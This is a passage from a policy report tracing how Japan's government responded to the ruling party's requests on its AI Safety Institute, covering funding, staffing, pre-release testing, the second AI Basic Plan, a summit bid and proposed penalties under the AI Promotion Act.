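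Coordination is therefore the most likely explanation, and there is no good evidence that the emergency proposal itself changed the plan's text. The proposal was probably more useful in supporting requests that the plan did not cover. Grants, higher pay and a new supervisor required money or legal changes, and the governing party's public support would have helped officials who wanted them. The Cabinet Office still treated the paper as current after the cabinet adopted the plan. In January 2026 its officials set out the party's requests beside Takaichi's instruction on AISI, and slides from March on AISI's website present the plan and the party's proposal together as "next steps".

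## What became of the requests on the safety institute

The government found money for AISI quickly but moved slowly on requests that needed new rules or a change in the law. The Cabinet Office responded to the party's requests one by one in early 2026, so the evidence is best for January to April. Some later outcomes, including AISI's size at the end of the year, are unknown.

### Money and supervision

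The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion for AISI, about 23 times the amount in the previous year's supplementary budget. According to its January slides, the Cabinet Office planned to transfer the money to the economy ministry on 30 January.

The Cabinet Office wanted AISI to develop ways to check the safety of Japanese-language output, and guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Some of the money would pay the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body, to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. The Cabinet Office also planned a study of how to evaluate AI before release, and work on a dedicated test environment for these evaluations.

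The work continued after the fiscal year ended on 31 March. In its slides of 7 April, Japan's Cabinet Office listed spending this budget as one of the main reasons for sending more officials to AISI.

In January, officials treated regular operating grants and joint supervision by the Cabinet Office as questions for the medium or long term. By April, they wanted to study both before the end of spring. In a discussion paper it gave the expert panel that month, the Cabinet Office still promised only to consider them. Regular grants had therefore not replaced one-off money by the start of fiscal 2026. The next chance to include them is the fiscal 2027 budget, whose draft the cabinet would normally approve in late December.

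### Recruits, secondees and pay

In April the Cabinet Office put AISI's staff at 31, the same figure as in January, but it had reused its January comparison table, so the number may have been out of date. According to Cabinet Office minutes, Onoda told the expert panel on 9 April that work to strengthen AISI's functions and staff was already under way, but gave no figure. It is not known whether AISI has since reached 60 staff.

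Even if AISI reaches the planned 100 people by the end of fiscal 2028, in March 2029, it will have only half of the 200 that Prime Minister Takaichi set as a goal more than three years earlier.

There is better evidence that the party's proposal affected secondments. In mid-February, the Cabinet Office began asking ministries for officials to start between April and July. It noted that some ministries had already approached it in response to the party's proposal and similar requests. But it asked only the ministries it needed people from, whereas the party wanted every ministry to take part. It was still negotiating the 13 posts in April, so the number of officials who arrived is unknown.

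In January the Cabinet Office assigned the economy ministry and IPA to adjust pay rules so that AISI could offer high, flexible salaries. The April slides do not list pay among the unresolved questions. IPA may have changed its rules by then, but this is less likely because the party asked for higher pay again in May.

Pay alone might not be enough. A member of a government working group warned that companies train AI specialists and then lose them to better-paying rivals, and wanted a proper career path for these specialists. Officials included a similar idea in their plans for AISI, promising that working with the institute would help researchers' careers.

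### Testing models before release

AISI's memorandum with Anthropic dates from 29 October 2025, the day the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi. Amodei also spoke to the LDP's digital headquarters that day, according to a list of meetings in the Japanese text of the party's 2026 white paper.

Besides the work on evaluation methods and tools, the Cabinet Office's summary of the memorandum lists only exchanges of views on AI trends and future technology. It includes no requirement that Anthropic supply a model before release or delay a launch if AISI finds a problem, though the full memorandum may contain more.

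In the April slides, the Cabinet Office went further. Once AISI had its test environment, the office wanted it to check whether frontier models, including new products from companies that had signed memoranda, could be misused. AISI would start with language models and later test agents and physical AI. The roadmap includes tests related to chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement, as well as cooperation with more developers.

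This is the closest the government came to the party's goal of having developers commission AISI to test their models. But a "new product" may already be on sale, and the plan depended on companies agreeing to take part. The Cabinet Office did not name any model that AISI had tested or any developer that had promised early access.

In the same month, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because the model could find large numbers of unknown software flaws, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). Without early access, a safety institute could not have examined Mythos at that point.

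日本時事新聞 reported that by November a government working group was describing AISI as an institute that evaluates the safety of AI models. That suggests progress since January, when the Cabinet Office said AISI could not run its own evaluations. But the report does not name any models, so it is not evidence that AISI tests them before release.

### The party's white paper and the second plan

In its white paper, published on 19 May, the party mostly repeated the emergency proposal's requests on AISI and asked the Cabinet Office to carry them out with the economy ministry and others. It kept the UK institute as the benchmark but did not repeat the target of 60. It did call for the Cabinet Office's own AI policy office to at least double in size quickly.

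*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026; English translation dated 14 July) describes AISI's work at greater length than the first plan but makes less specific commitments on staff.

| Subject | White Paper 2.0, May 2026 | Second AI Basic Plan, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's staff | More and better staff, with the UK institute as the benchmark | Recruit more technical specialists; no number or British benchmark in the passages on AISI |
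| Secondments | More officials from each ministry | A whole-government effort; no mention of secondment in the passages on AISI |
| Pay | High and flexible salaries for experts | Nothing in the passages on AISI |
| Funding and supervision | A secure financial basis; joint supervision only by reference to the emergency proposal | Cabinet Office as lead ministry; nothing on grants or joint supervision in the passages on AISI |
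| Frontier models | International talks on timely audits of especially powerful models | "Proactive evaluation" of highly capable models to deter threats to national security |
| Cybersecurity | AISI to help the National Cybersecurity Office collect and analyse information on attacks and flaws | AISI to evaluate models' cybersecurity performance |
| AI summit | Bid to host in fiscal 2028 | Host one "at an early date" |

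The new plan has no staff target, which is a step back from the first plan's promise to double AISI's staff immediately. The government may have thought it was already carrying out that promise, since the new plan mentions that it has strengthened AISI's functions. Without a number, though, it is harder to hold the government to account.

The party proposed more work for AISI while the institute's staffing was still unsettled. Besides the work on cyberattacks, it wanted the education ministry to set up a working group with AISI on guidelines for companies that provide AI to schools. People consulted on the government's plans had already advised officials to set priorities that matched AISI's resources and timetable.

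In May the party's white paper called for AISI to be at the centre of technical evaluation capabilities covering model evaluation, traceability, guardrails and information sharing in a crisis. The July plan has the same list in the same order. This is stronger evidence of the party's influence than the similar phrases in the December papers, because here the party published first.

Ideas also moved from the government to the party. The Cabinet Office had used the phrase "responsible agile governance" in April, meaning rules that the government keeps revising as technology changes, and both documents call for it. Naoto Ikegai and the lawyer Atsushi Okada sat on both the government's expert panel and the party's working group, so they could have carried ideas either way.

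The white paper's list of meetings also helps explain where the emergency proposal came from. On 26 November 2025, Murakami spoke to the party about strengthening AISI, and the Cabinet Office briefed it on similar institutes abroad. The party discussed a draft of the proposal on 17 December. So three weeks before the party wrote to the government on their behalf, AISI and the Cabinet Office had a chance to tell it what they needed.

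The party also claimed in the white paper that the AI Promotion Act had provided a legal basis for AISI's establishment, although the Act does not mention the institute.

### The summit

In January the Cabinet Office was planning for Japan to host a summit in 2028 or later, after the Swiss one. Officials had heard that at least one other country was considering a bid, and they would use the Indian summit in February to find out which others were interested. They still had to work out the budget, agenda, city, date and guest list.

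The government hoped a summit would attract foreign companies, skilled workers and investment, and give Japan more influence over international rules. It also thought the event could interest more Japanese people in AI.

The party's request in May for a bid for fiscal 2028 (April 2028 to March 2029) therefore matched what officials were already planning. The second plan then formally committed the government to hosting a summit, with the work led by the Cabinet Office with the foreign ministry. This commitment is firmer than Takaichi's instruction of December 2025, but the plan does not set a year. It is not known whether other countries have agreed to Japan hosting.

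### Would new penalties make testing less voluntary?

In the white paper, the party repeated its April call to study penalties for businesses that ignore requests for information under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. It argued that Japan must not have less information in an emergency than the United States, Europe or China, whose governments have wider powers. It also wanted the government to keep studying whether developers of AI that is especially important to society should report on their safety arrangements, an idea from the working group's 2024 outline.

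Ikegai had made a similar point at the expert panel in April, when he noted that information-gathering under Article 16 was voluntary and asked how to make it more effective. The government promised in the July plan to keep reviewing the Act, but the passage on that review does not mention penalties.

A Cabinet Office working group began discussing changes to the law on 28 October. Its outline of 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 described in detail, has five parts:

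- a duty on providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures;
- a duty to report serious harm and to answer the government's requests for information;
- government powers to recommend safety measures and order companies to take them;
- penalties for failing to report or obey;
- a larger role for AISI.

The group wanted to limit the new duties to risks such as cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and AI behaving in unexpected ways. Foreign companies would have to comply if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. The group had not decided how capable a model must be for the rules to apply.

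It also reported that some businesses had refused to cooperate with investigations under Article 16. This weakens the argument by a member of the AI Strategy Council in 2025 that a law without penalties would encourage companies to talk to officials early. The group did not name the businesses or the investigations, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was.

The new duties would help the government obtain information, especially after something has gone wrong. They would not necessarily give AISI access to unreleased models, because none of the five parts explicitly requires developers to submit models for testing. If the standard for adequate safety measures let companies use an outside evaluation to help show compliance, developers would have a new reason to go to AISI.

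Developers disagreed about how far the law should go. At the group's meeting on 11 November, Anthropic's Japanese arm supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models and thought voluntary efforts were not enough. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release.

Anthropic also wanted countries to accept a single evaluation of each model. This could work against AISI, because a British or American test would then be enough. It could also help AISI if other governments accepted its results, but they would first have to trust an institute with much less testing experience.

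The larger role for AISI might matter as much as the penalties, because writing its tasks into law would make it harder for a later cabinet to drop them. The amendment could also make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor, as the party wanted, although that is not among the five parts.

The government outlined a draft bill on 27 November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safety measures. The fine would be small for a company the size of Google. California's law on frontier models allows fines of up to $1 million, and the EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

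The government planned to publish its full reform proposals by the end of 2026, according to a Kyodo report summarised by ifeng. The November outline gave no date for sending a bill to parliament.
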